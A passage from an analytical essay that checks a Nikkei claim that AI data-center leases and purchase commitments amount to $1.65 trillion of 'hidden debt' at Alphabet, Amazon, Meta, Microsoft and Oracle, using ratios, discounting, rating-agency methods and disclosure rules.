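Leung called the $1.35 trillion an error and argued that the label "makes the comparison look more coherent than it is". The criticism of the label is fair, but the label did not make the commitments look larger relative to the companies' debt. If Nikkei had compared them with borrowings, it could have reported that hidden debt was almost four times actual debt, a more alarming headline than the one it ran.

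Total liabilities, if labeled as such, may even be the better base for comparison, because they include supplier bills and lease liabilities, which most of the commitments will become. Borrowings include neither, so using them would mean comparing future rent and equipment bills with bonds alone.

The label is more misleading when someone adds the $1.35 trillion to the $1.65 trillion. TechSpot's *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, and other US tech giants are hiding $1.65 trillion* (2026) credited Nikkei with an estimate of "roughly $3 trillion in total debt". About $920 billion of that sum is neither borrowings nor commitments. Adding only borrowings to Nikkei's commitments gives about $2.1 trillion, and whether even that total is debt depends on the commitments.

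The ratios for single companies vary much more than the total suggests.

| Company | Commitments in the rebuilt count | Multiple of total liabilities | Multiple of borrowings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $308.3 billion | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Amazon | $210.1 billion | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Meta | $420.6 billion | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Microsoft | $338.7 billion | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Oracle | $273.3 billion | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Nikkei's statement that hidden debt exceeds recorded debt is not true of Amazon, whose commitments are less than half of its liabilities. It would still be untrue if the higher figure of about $310 billion implied by Leung's total were correct.

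A high multiple of borrowings also doesn't indicate weak finances. Microsoft's is the highest because its borrowings equal only about a tenth of its equity. Oracle's multiple is a quarter of Microsoft's, but its borrowings are three times its equity. A company can lower its multiple by selling bonds, which increases its debt.

### Meta's "nearly triple"

Yamada wrote that Meta's off-balance-sheet debt of about $420 billion was "nearly triple its recorded debt". This comparison, for one company on one date, is a separate check on what Nikkei meant by recorded debt. Only total liabilities fit the phrase "nearly triple". The $420.55 billion was 2.8 times Meta's $151.6 billion of total liabilities at the end of March, compared with 7.2 times its $58.7 billion of borrowings and 4.8 times its borrowings and operating leases combined.

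Tom's Hardware compared the $420 billion with "$140 billion written on the balance sheet". The $140 billion does not match Meta's total liabilities in either March or December, and it is more than twice what Meta had borrowed. It is exactly a third of $420 billion, so the writer may have calculated it from "nearly triple" and ignored the "nearly".

Meta (2026) reported $83.66 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, about $25 billion more than three months earlier. If its commitments had stayed at the March level, the new borrowing would have cut the ratio from 7.2 to 5.0. A lower ratio can therefore result from more debt rather than an improvement in a company's finances.

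### Payments over decades against amounts owed today

A more serious problem with the comparison than the word "debt" is that the commitments are undiscounted, and some of the payments are decades away. In its note on *Commitments and Contingencies*, Meta said its leases that had not yet begun would start between 2026 and 2036 and have terms of up to 30 years, so the last payment could fall in the 2060s. At an interest rate of 5%, $1 due in 40 years is worth about 14 cents today.

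Bonds appear on a balance sheet at roughly the principal owed, without the interest due in later years, and leases appear at their present value. Nikkei therefore compares off-balance-sheet commitments that include the cost of paying over time with recorded amounts that mostly exclude it.

Amazon's filing shows the size of the effect because it lists the undiscounted payments on the company's recorded obligations in the same table as its commitments. Amazon's borrowings, leases and financing obligations (money it owes on certain warehouses and data centers) had a recorded value of about $235 billion. The payments on them, including interest, total $340 billion. Amazon's $210.1 billion of commitments equal 89% of the recorded value and 62% of the payments. Comparing undiscounted commitments with the recorded value makes the ratio about 45% larger than it would be if both sides were undiscounted.

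The other way to make the sides comparable is to discount the commitments. No one outside the companies can do this exactly, since most of them do not publish a full payment schedule, but a simple calculation gives an idea of the scale. It uses a 5% interest rate throughout and two assumptions about timing:

- The companies pay the $821.4 billion of rent in equal annual amounts over 15 years, on leases that begin three years from now. As with the $15 billion lease, the payments are then worth about 60% of their face value today, or $491 billion.
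- They pay the $729.6 billion of purchase commitments in five equal amounts, one at the end of each of the next five years. These are worth (1 − 1.05^−5) / (5 × 0.05), or about 87% of their face value, which is $632 billion.

The rebuilt total falls from $1.55 trillion to about $1.12 trillion, which is 0.8 times total liabilities and 2.6 times borrowings. If the extra $100 billion or so in Nikkei's total also consists of purchase commitments, the same method reduces $1.65 trillion to about $1.21 trillion, or 0.9 times total liabilities.

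The timing is a guess, and earlier payments would be worth more. Amazon's actual payment schedule provides a check. If Amazon pays everything due after 2030 in equal amounts over the following ten years, its commitments are worth about 76% of their face value when discounted at 5%. At 3.8%, the average rate on its recorded operating leases, they are worth about 80%.

These differences are large enough to affect Nikkei's main claim. A cut of a little over 18% would bring $1.65 trillion below $1.35 trillion, and every version of the calculation here cuts it by more than that, although the version at 3.8% does so only narrowly. So Yamada's statement that the hidden debt exceeds "actual debt" is probably wrong if "actual debt" means total liabilities and both sides are measured in today's money. If it means borrowings, the statement is correct, because even the discounted commitments are more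 than twice as large as the borrowings.

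## Whether the commitments should be called debt

Discounting and relabeling change the size of Nikkei's comparison, but they don't settle whether the commitments are debt in the first place. The argument for "hidden debt" rests on four premises:

1. The companies have signed contracts that bind them to pay.
2. They would have to pay even if demand for AI fell.
3. The contracts finance assets in the way a loan would.
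4. Investors cannot easily see the payments.

Calling the commitments "debt" depends on premises 1 to 3, and calling them "hidden" depends on premise 4. Roughly half of the $1.65 trillion is rent on unfinished buildings, and most of the rest is payment for goods and services. The argument is much stronger for the rent than for the other commitments.

### How binding the contracts are

Leases and purchase commitments bind the companies from the day they sign, but many binding contracts are not debts. A lender has already handed over the money, whereas the landlord and the chip supplier still have to deliver. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, made this point about leases in a statement to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*. He said the companies had yet to receive the services that would trigger a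 liability, "but they will", and had not avoided one "through structuring".

Whether the supplier has delivered matters most when a buyer backs out. A lender may lose the whole principal if a borrower defaults, but a supplier that hasn't shipped the servers can sell them to someone else. It would then usually claim only the shortfall in price, which could be close to zero while chips are scarce.

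Purchase commitments also vary more than leases in how firmly they bind. Leung found that some companies' totals include open purchase orders and payments that depend on project milestones, in addition to contracts with minimums and exit fees. Axios noted that the companies could in theory renegotiate. Borrowers seldom renegotiate bonds unless they are in trouble, but a supplier might readily agree to replace an order for this year's chips with a larger order for next year's.

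### What the companies would owe in a slump

Long leases would do the most harm if demand for AI computing fell. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, but its customer contracts last up to five years. On those terms, Oracle would owe at least ten more years of rent after its first customers' contracts expired. Andrew Chang, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, called the mismatch an "absolutely key risk" in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, an August 2026 Reuters article.

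Oracle could sublet the space, but probably for less than it pays. If it owed $1 billion a year and found a subtenant at $600 million, it would lose $400 million every year until the lease ended. A company that had borrowed to build the same data center would be in much the same position, with a half-empty building and a fixed payment. In one respect the tenant is worse off. Moody's pointed out in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that a company cannot sell a leased data center or pledge it to raise more money. (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest networks of data centers.)

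Orders for equipment restrict the buyer less, because its obligation ends once it has taken delivery and paid. A company that had ordered $10 billion of servers before a crash would still have to pay for them and would own machines worth less than they cost, but it could then stop ordering. Long electricity contracts, such as Alphabet's, are exceptions because they have minimum payments and run as late as 2047.

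A company can also use the spare capacity itself. S&P considers Oracle more exposed than Amazon, Google and Microsoft because those three have internal workloads, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. Internal use limits the waste, but Google would still be paying for computing power that no outside customer wanted.

### Whose loan it is

A long lease on a finished building is effectively financing. The landlord pays for the building, the tenant uses it, and the rent repays the cost plus something like interest. For this reason, the tenant records a liability under US GAAP when the lease begins.

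Before that date the tenant has received nothing, but the developer can already show the signed lease to lenders and borrow to build. Morgan Stanley's researchers, quoted by Axios, said that suppliers and developers can borrow against the commitments before the technology companies pay anything or record a liability. The US Federal Reserve described the same practice in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Fed found that these arrangements let companies with strong credit support projects with weaker credit. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt.

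Many of the leases involve borrowing, but other companies did the borrowing. The technology company's promise is closer to a guarantee of income for the developer, provided the developer finishes the building.

Ordering servers is mostly unlike borrowing. A company that orders $100 million of servers and pays within a couple of months of delivery gets hardly any credit, and the order uses up cash rather than supplying it. If the company sells bonds to pay the bill, the bonds are the debt, and counting the order as well would count the same money twice.

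Contracts for cloud capacity are harder to classify. Suppose a smaller cloud company borrows to buy servers and Meta agrees to pay to use them for five years. If the contract counts as a service, Meta records no lease liability, but the cloud company's lenders rely on Meta's payments just as a landlord's lenders rely on a tenant's rent. A substantial part of Meta's $237.7 billion of purchase commitments is for cloud capacity, but Meta doesn't disclose how much, so outsiders can't work out what share of its total resembles debt.

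Together, the first three premises support calling leases debt-like before they begin and debt afterward. They also support calling some capacity and power contracts debt-like, but not ordinary equipment orders. Leung similarly concludes that some of the commitments are economically debt-like, but that "the entire $1.65 trillion is not debt".

### Why other counts are higher or lower

Other analysts added up these commitments before and after Nikkei. The totals range from $662 billion to more than $3 trillion, mainly because they cover different companies, categories and dates.

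| Count | Date of the figures | Companies | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's, February 2026 | End of 2025 | Nikkei's five | All leases, whether or not they have begun | $969 billion, including $662 billion not yet begun |
| Nikkei, July 2026 | March to May 2026 | The same five | Leases not yet begun, and very likely purchase commitments | $1.65 trillion |
| Moody's, in Ma, July 2026 | Not given | Not given | Described as off-balance-sheet deals | $1.2 trillion, including over $820 billion for unfinished data centers |
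| Morgan Stanley, in Axios, August 2026 | Recent filings | The five plus Nvidia and Broadcom | Leases not yet begun and purchase commitments | About $3 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg, November 2026 | June 2026 | The same seven | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |

In February, Moody's divided its $969 billion into $202 billion of operating leases, $105 billion of finance leases and $662 billion of leases that had not begun. Only the $662 billion is comparable with the lease half of Nikkei's total. Three years earlier, all the companies' leases totaled $211 billion.

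The later Moody's total of $1.2 trillion probably measures something different from Nikkei's $1.65 trillion. Its "more than $820 billion" for data centers under construction is almost exactly Leung's $821.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. If Moody's arranged its figures as it had in February, the remaining $380 billion or so would be leases that had already begun, and most of those are on the balance sheet. In that case, the $1.2 trillion includes no server orders, and Ma's description of it as off-balance-sheet is too broad. Moody's called the deals debt-equivalent liabilities, a label that would suit a total made up only of leases.

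Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion of leases that had not begun and $1.7 trillion of purchases, which add up to about $2.8 trillion rather than $3 trillion. This is about $1.15 trillion more than Nikkei's total, mostly because Morgan Stanley's count was later. By then, leases had grown by almost $300 billion, and Alphabet's purchase commitments had risen from $232.7 billion in March to $707 billion. Much of the rest comes from Nvidia, which had $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that rebuilt the Fed's total from company filings.

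Adding Nvidia's commitments counts some hardware twice, a problem that Nikkei's list mostly avoids. Nvidia orders components to build the chips that Microsoft or Meta has ordered from it, so the two companies' figures include some of the same hardware at different stages of production. Neither figure is wrong, because each company owes its own supplier.

Guarantees are a small part of the total, despite the warnings about them. Even with each one counted at its maximum, they come to $115 billion in Cape Fear's reconstruction, about 4% of $3.18 trillion. But they are growing fast. In August, Nvidia signed one worth up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio. Alphabet's backstops of other companies' data center leases reached $48 billion by the end of September, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026).

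The rating agency KBRA arrived at $3.2 trillion for the same seven companies, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024. But KBRA's *AI Credit* (2026) advised readers to analyze debt-like obligations, operating commitments and contingent support separately because they are not "economically uniform". The Fed likewise warned that its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, whereas Nikkei compared commitments with debt in its headline.

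### How Moody's and S&P adjust debt

Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its lenders. They adjust its reported figures before calculating the ratios they use, so they have to decide what counts as debt.

Moody's adds leases to a company's debt once they begin, so its debt figures in February did not yet include the $662 billion. Moody's calculated that this sum equaled 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. It cautioned that the $662 billion was undiscounted and that the amount eventually added to debt would be smaller. If the leases resemble the $15 billion lease at 5% interest, which had an opening liability of 69% of its face value, they would add about $458 billion over several years, or 78% of adjusted debt.

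For most leases, the disagreement is therefore only about timing. Short leases that come with a guarantee, such as Meta's in Louisiana, are a harder case. A tenant counts rent for an extension only if it is "reasonably certain" to extend, which Moody's takes to mean more than 70% certain. The tenant records a liability for guaranteeing the building's value only if a payment is "probable", and a payment is probable only if the tenant will probably leave.

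Suppose there is a 60% chance that a tenant will stay after four years. That is too low to count the later rent, and the 40% chance that it will leave is too low to record anything for the guarantee. The balance sheet then includes only four years of rent, although the tenant will either stay and pay more rent or leave and perhaps have to pay under the guarantee. Moody's said it might make a special adjustment to debt in such cases, based on the cash it expects the company to pay.

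S&P took a more lenient view of the Louisiana deal. In October 2025 it made no debt adjustment for Meta's guarantee because an outside appraiser had valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). S&P said it would keep watching and might adjust later, whatever the accounting treatment. Its reasoning is fine as long as the appraisal holds, but Meta would most likely have to pay when demand for data centers had collapsed, and an appraisal made during a boom is weak evidence about that. (IFR, a trade publication on capital markets, also reported that the entity that issued the project's bonds had hired S&P to analyze the structure. Issuers routinely pay for ratings, and most of the issuers that Moody's rates pay Moody's too.)

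Neither agency treats a large total of commitments as evidence of imminent trouble. Moody's gave Microsoft its top rating, Aaa, in the same February report. Ma wrote that when Moody's published the $1.2 trillion figure, it said the companies' balance sheets were among the most robust in the corporate world and their investment-grade ratings faced no imminent risk. KBRA found that six of its seven companies had debt, including leases, of less than 1.5 times their annual earnings on its measure.

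### Why S&P cut Oracle's rating

Oracle is the exception. On July 9, 2026, twelve days before the Nikkei study, S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. A further cut would reduce its bonds to junk status.

S&P's reasons, as reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, were mainly about cash. Oracle had told investors it would spend $90 billion to $95 billion on capital investment in the year to May 2027, while S&P had expected $60 billion. S&P now forecast that Oracle would spend nearly $42 billion more than its operations brought in, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion. S&P said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required". It also worried about Oracle's dependence on one customer, OpenAI.

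S&P measures leverage as the ratio of adjusted debt to EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). S&P expected the ratio to reach about 4.5, above the limit of 4 it had set for a BBB rating. Chang later told Reuters that the ratio was 3.6 in May and would peak at 4.4. S&P would consider cutting the rating again if the ratio stayed above 4.5.

PPC Land wrote that S&P had added Oracle's $260 billion of future leases and $13 billion of purchase obligations to its debt. The ratios don't allow for that. Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was 4.3 times EBITDA, Ranganathan calculated, so EBITDA was about $30 billion. With another $273 billion of debt the ratio would have been about 13, not 3.6. More likely S&P adds the leases as they begin, which it expects between the financial years 2027 and 2029. (The two amounts also confirm the split of Oracle's total that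 the rebuilt count reached by subtraction.)

When the leases begin, the $260 billion would become an opening liability of nearly $160 billion, more than Oracle's reported debt. This assumes 15-year leases and 7% interest, roughly what investors were demanding on Oracle's bonds in August, which together put the liability at about 61% of face value. Even if Oracle borrowed nothing else, its EBITDA would have to grow from $30 billion to about $65 billion to keep the ratio at 4.4. The calculation is rough because S&P makes other adjustments, but it indicates how much Oracle's rating depends on data centers that have not yet earned anything.

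### The companies' reply

The companies' answer is that customers have already promised to pay. Matt Garman of Amazon denied that its investments are speculative, and Nikkei put the combined backlog of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon at about $1.45 trillion at the end of March. Subtracting Meta's and Oracle's figures from Nikkei's $1.65 trillion leaves about $957 billion of commitments for those three companies, so their backlog was about 1.5 times as large. (Against the $857 billion in the rebuilt count, it was about 1.7 times.)

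The backlog figure is good evidence that the companies have more than hope to justify what they are building. But it leaves out Meta, which had the largest commitments of the five in March. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, who don't sign 15-year contracts.

Backlog is also revenue rather than profit. A cloud company has to pay for chips, power and staff to deliver what it has sold, and only what remains can go toward rent. The revenue also depends on customers paying what they have committed to. Oracle's backlog of $638 billion was 2.3 times its commitments, a higher ratio than at the other three companies, but Oracle also has the weakest credit of the five.

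OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog, or roughly $319 billion, which would be $64 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report on figures that OpenAI gave investors, which put its revenue in late September at a yearly rate of just under $50 billion. At that level, OpenAI's entire revenue would not cover its average yearly bill from Oracle, so it would have to grow or keep raising money from investors. The contract probably ramps up over time, and OpenAI may well keep growing. If it could neither grow nor raise money, S&P said, Oracle might be unable to get out of its huge leases, or might have to rent the space to new tenants on worse terms.

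Investors already seem to connect the two companies. On October 8, the day of that report, shares of Oracle fell about 6% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 8%. A figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI's revenue had been circulating, and the report attributed the difference to how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners. One day of trading proves little, but the suppliers' shares fell even though their own contracts had not changed.

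Another weakness is that some suppliers invest in their own customers. 金融界's *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Nikkei study, described how Nvidia and the large technology companies put money into AI developers and data center operators, which spend it on chips and cloud services from the same investors. This makes it hard to tell how much demand comes from people who use AI.

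Amazon has two deals of this kind, with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Amazon provided the full $20 billion it has promised Anthropic, and Anthropic spent it all on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would report $20 billion of sales and own a larger claim on Anthropic, but it would only have recovered its own cash, less the cost of providing the service. The contract would be genuine but weak evidence of outside demand. Garman's denial is fair in that Amazon has signed customers, but some of their ability to pay comes from Amazon.

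There is still evidence that the demand is real. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, told City AM that cloud companies could still rent out six-year-old A100 chips. S&P also thought demand was strong and noted that Oracle had begun requiring customers to pay in advance. Oracle received $11.4 billion in such prepayments in the three months to August, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Prepayments are much better evidence of demand than backlog because Oracle already has the money, although it still has to provide the service.

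### When the payments fall due

A company gets into trouble when it can't make a payment on time, so the payment schedule matters at least as much as the total. Amazon's table for the end of 2025 lists the payments due in each of the next five years.

| Due in | Leases not yet begun | Purchase obligations | Sum | Principal and interest on long-term debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $5.8 billion | $19.9 billion | $25.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
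| 2027 | $9.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $18.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2028 | $6.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $13.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2029 | $6.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $13.2 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 2030 | $6.7 billion | $6.6 billion | $13.3 billion | $6.4 billion |
| After 2030 | $61.7 billion | $35.5 billion | $97.2 billion | $73.5 billion |
| Total | $96.4 billion | $84.8 billion | $181.1 billion | $108.2 billion |

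Amazon's off-balance-sheet payments were larger than its debt payments in every year, and almost five times as large in 2026. Someone who looked only at its bonds would have missed most of what it had to pay. This is the best argument for looking at the commitments, whether or not they are called debt.

Amazon's commitments were nevertheless small compared with its cash from operations. Britzman expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to generate nearly $700 billion of cash from operations in 2026, and considered off-balance-sheet arrangements modest by comparison. If Amazon generated only a fifth of that total, or about $140 billion, its $25.7 billion of commitments due in 2026 would take about 18% of its cash from operations.

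However, the companies plan to spend far more than they have committed. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projected in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, that the five companies' capital spending would exceed $800 billion in 2026 and surpass their combined operating cash flow for the first time. S&P Global Ratings forecast in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) that all of these companies, and SpaceX, would have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Britzman had assumed that four of the companies would spend a little over $600 billion, so the companies now have less financial room than that comparison suggested.

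In a slump, a company would cut the spending it had not yet committed to. Amazon could probably cancel or postpone most of its planned investment and pay for its signed contracts with money from its other businesses. That would be unpleasant for its suppliers but would not threaten its solvency. The danger grows as commitments make up more of the planned spending, because the company can cut less. KBRA raised the same concern, writing that contractual commitments are reducing future financial flexibility.

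Oracle has less room to absorb its future rent. EconoTimes reported that its leases that had not yet started had grown to $288 billion by the end of August. Spread over 15 to 19 years, the rent would be $15 billion to $19 billion a year. Oracle's operations brought in about $23.1 billion in the three months to August, or $11.7 billion without customers' prepayments. At the lower rate, the rent would take between a third and two-fifths of a year's operating cash flow if the new data centers earned nothing. They should earn a good deal, but that again depends on customers such as OpenAI.

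### Whether disclosure in the notes is "hidden"

Professional readers of company filings can find ordinary leases and purchase commitments there. Moody's published its lease total five months before Nikkei's article. Cape Fear Advisors, a small newsletter, used seven sets of filings to rebuild the total in the Fed's chart and came within about 4% of it.

Oracle's investors had also reacted to its obligations before Nikkei published. The company's June results disclosed roughly $260 billion of future leases and negative free cash flow, and Ranganathan wrote that the disclosures rattled investors. By early August Oracle's share price had halved, and insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost about $215,000 a year, compared with around $80,000 for its peers. The leases were only part of the cause, because Oracle's cash deficit and S&P's downgrade also contributed.

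The word "hidden" is easier to defend for the details of the commitments. The big buyers count purchase commitments differently, a problem that persisted in their September filings, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Moody's complained that companies can leave out likely lease extensions and need not update investors on what a guarantee might cost them. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that the new financing structures "obscure contingent obligations". Lichtenberg reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

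Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* went further and claimed that investors are pricing risk they can't fully see, citing the leases in Moody's report. The leases are a poor example, since Moody's took them from public filings. Guarantees, optional renewals and the debts of separate data center companies would be better examples. Nikkei's method appears to leave all of these out, so the word "hidden" describes them better than it describes the commitments in the $1.65 trillion total.

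Why a commitment is off the balance sheet is a separate question from whether it is debt. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb tells prospective data center investors that off-balance-sheet structures let the technology companies build "without inflating their leverage ratios". An unnamed bank analyst told IFR that companies "simply want to get the cost of building these projects off the balance sheet". Those remarks are about joint ventures and similar deals. When a company orders servers for next year, US GAAP requires it to keep the order off its balance sheet, whatever its motive.

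### What a change in the rules could fix

Gonzales told IFR that the accounting for Meta's Louisiana deal under current rules is "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Neither the IFR article nor Moody's February report mentions a proposal by the FASB, the SEC or Congress to change those rules. The four senators who wrote to regulators in January asked for an investigation of AI-related debt, which could lead to new rules.

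Recording every lease at signing would be the most direct response to Nikkei's headline, and would add hundreds of billions of dollars to both liabilities and assets. Moody's instead wanted investors to learn of material changes in what a company expects to pay under a guarantee, even when payment is not probable, so they could see the risk growing.

A standard table of obligations would solve most of the problems Leung and others had adding up the purchases. The SEC required one until it abolished the rule in 2020. A revived version could separate leases from equipment, power and cloud capacity, use one date for each company, and include contracts with less than a year left. It would also need a column for guarantees that lists the maximum payment separately from the amount the company expects to pay.
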